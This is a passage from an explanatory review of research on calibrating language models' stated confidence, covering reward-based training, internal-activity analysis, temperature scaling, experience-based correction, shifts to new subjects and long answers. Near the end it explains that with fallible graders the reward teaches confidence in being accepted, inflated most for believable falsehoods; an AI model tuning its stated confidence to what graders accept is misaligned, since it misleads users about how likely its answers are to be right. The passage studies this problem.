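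Damani and colleagues also tried separation, with less success. They applied the squared gap only to the analysis and confidence of a model they had already trained on correctness. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.08, but its AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.53, compared with 0.69 when they trained on correctness and the squared gap together from the start. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to repairing a model whose confidence has already been damaged, and it improved the scale of the confidence much more than the ranking. Ma and colleagues trained the answers and the confidence at the same time, which may be why their version worked better.

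### Does training reveal a signal or create one?

Although the repair failed, the model's responses and answer probabilities still contained information about correctness that its stated confidence did not express. Damani and colleagues trained a second model of the same size to judge the first model's responses, and it separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA with an AUROC of 0.66. The first model's answer probability did better, at 0.72.

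Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's internals before and after training it on factual questions with the same reward as Damani and colleagues. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that stated 35.8% confidence for every answer would have had a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model had learned more than its average accuracy.

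Guo and colleagues then compared the arrangement of the model's internal activity before and after training, layer by layer, at the position where it states its confidence. The arrangement stayed almost the same in every layer. Training mainly changed how the last layers turned this activity into a number. The model had given high confidence to most answers, right or wrong, but after training it gave low confidence to many of the wrong ones. They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

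That is the most likely explanation, but a comparison of overall arrangement could miss a small new component. Other evidence also supports this explanation. Damani and colleagues trained separate models to judge answers with or without the written analysis of uncertainty. The analysis helped small judges but not one with 7 billion parameters, which could apparently find the same information in the solution itself. So the analysis seems to have made existing information easier to use.

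Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, and here the internal changes were much larger. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. Using the marker therefore pays when

3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p)

that is, when the chance of being right is below 57%. After this training, the activity in the model's later layers differed more and more from the original, which suggests that the model had built a new internal state for signalling doubt.

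The markers can prompt a search for documents before the model commits to an answer. In one test, 53% of the answers were wrong, and a system that combined the marker with a reading of the model's internal activity flagged 88% of them. About 80% of the answers it flagged were wrong, which means it also flagged about a quarter of the right answers. The markers alone caught fewer errors. Across six sets of questions, they appeared in 59% of wrong answers after training, compared with 38% before.

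### Correcting confidence after training

Changing a model's training is expensive, and users of commercial models cannot do it. The alternative is to adjust the model's confidence using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the model's confidence by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme.

| Method | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
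|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| One constant for all questions | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| A constant that depends on the question | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Training with the squared-gap reward | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Rescaling halved the ECE but left most wrong answers with a confidence above 50%. Part of the trained model's advantage in the last column comes from how hard the questions were. The model answered only 27% of them correctly, and any well-calibrated model with that accuracy would rarely have a confidence above 50%.

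A new scale also depends on the questions used to fit it. Suppose answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 60% of the time on a set where the model's overall accuracy is 70%. The new scale will turn 95% into 60%. If the model then moves to a subject where its accuracy is 30%, and its ratings are spread among right answers and among wrong answers as before, the odds that such an answer is right become

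(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7) / (0.7 / 0.3) = 0.28

or a chance of 22%. The corrected figure of 60% is now far too high, although the model's behaviour has not changed.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, make the correction depend on the task. Their method keeps a record of a model's past work and uses it as follows:

1. The model completes a task, writes a short reflection and states its confidence.
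2. A program finds the 50 most similar past cases, counting cases as similar if both the task and the stated confidence were close. It calculates the share that the model got right.
3. The model reads these cases, including lessons it wrote after learning each outcome, and states its confidence again.
4. The final figure is the average of the share and the new statement.

If the model was right in 60% of similar cases and now states 70% confidence, the result is 65%. Unlike a single new scale applied to every answer, this method can change how the answers rank by confidence, because the same stated confidence may lead to different results for an easy sum and a difficult proof.

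Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine sets of tasks. The method ranked answers at least as well as agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its ECE was much lower. In tasks where a model acts over many steps, leaving out the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points.

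In the word-pair experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, by contrast, true feedback on earlier judgements barely improved a model's confidence. The model in that experiment learned only whether its last judgement had been right, whereas here a program selects the relevant cases and does the counting, so the model does not have to discover the pattern itself.

### New subjects

The average results for unfamiliar questions hide large differences between question sets. Damani and colleagues' model, trained on HotpotQA with the squared gap, had an ECE of 0.06 on trivia, but 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure facts, and 0.30 on common-sense questions. It answered 12% of the SimpleQA questions and 91% of the common-sense ones correctly. Together with the Brier scores, these figures imply an average confidence of about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on the common-sense questions, a difference of only 15 points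 when accuracy differed by 79. The model had apparently learned a range of confidence that suited its training questions and adjusted it too little when the difficulty changed.

The separate judge depended even more on its training questions. A version trained with the squared gap had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA but 0.63 on school mathematics, where 80% of the answers were right, which implies an average confidence of about 17%. Its ECE on SimpleQA was only 0.06, but a judge that gives low confidence to most unfamiliar answers will look well calibrated wherever most of them are wrong.

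Training on one subject can also harm answers on another. Damani and colleagues trained a second version on mathematics after showing it 500 examples of detailed uncertainty analysis. Its confidence separated right from wrong mathematics answers better than that of the version without these examples (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). But it was less accurate on other subjects (43.8% versus 50.9%), partly because it sometimes put a random number where the answer should go. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy on those subjects to 49.8%.

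A record borrowed from another set of tasks, or even another model, can help in a new subject. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that such records usually worked nearly as well as the model's own, but failed where the models made different mistakes. Borrowed records may therefore be least useful for confident errors, which are the hardest to catch and are often specific to one model.

### Long answers and answers nobody can check

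Length alone is not an obstacle. The tasks that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used included repairs to real software and sequences of about thirty actions, but each had a test that showed whether the result was right. A long factual answer is harder because it may be partly right. If it contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 36%. A confidence of 36% in the whole answer would be accurate, but it would not show the reader which claim to check.

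One solution is to have the model state a confidence for each part of its response. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes a method that asks for a confidence after every sentence and rewards it according to whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) similarly trained Qwen3-8B to give three possible answers, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between each answer's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Where only one answer can be right, the confidences must also total no more than 100%.

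This requirement addresses a fault in Damani and colleagues' earlier method, which could give high confidence to several contradictory answers. In a test of medical diagnosis, the new model's sets of three answers included 0.77 correct conditions on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But the new model's first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The benefit therefore depends on whether a user wants one diagnosis or a list.

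All these methods still need someone to mark the answers. When the marker is a person or another model that makes mistakes, the reward teaches confidence in being accepted, which may differ from the chance of being right. If graders accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

q = 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p)

For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, this is 43%. The error is greatest for believable falsehoods, because graders accept those most often.

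Confidence trained on answers researchers can check may carry over to answers they can't, but they can measure this only on questions with known answers. The graduate-level science questions in Damani and colleagues' tests are a partial substitute, because few people could mark them without an expert's answer key. The model trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.55 on these questions, with a margin of error of 0.05.
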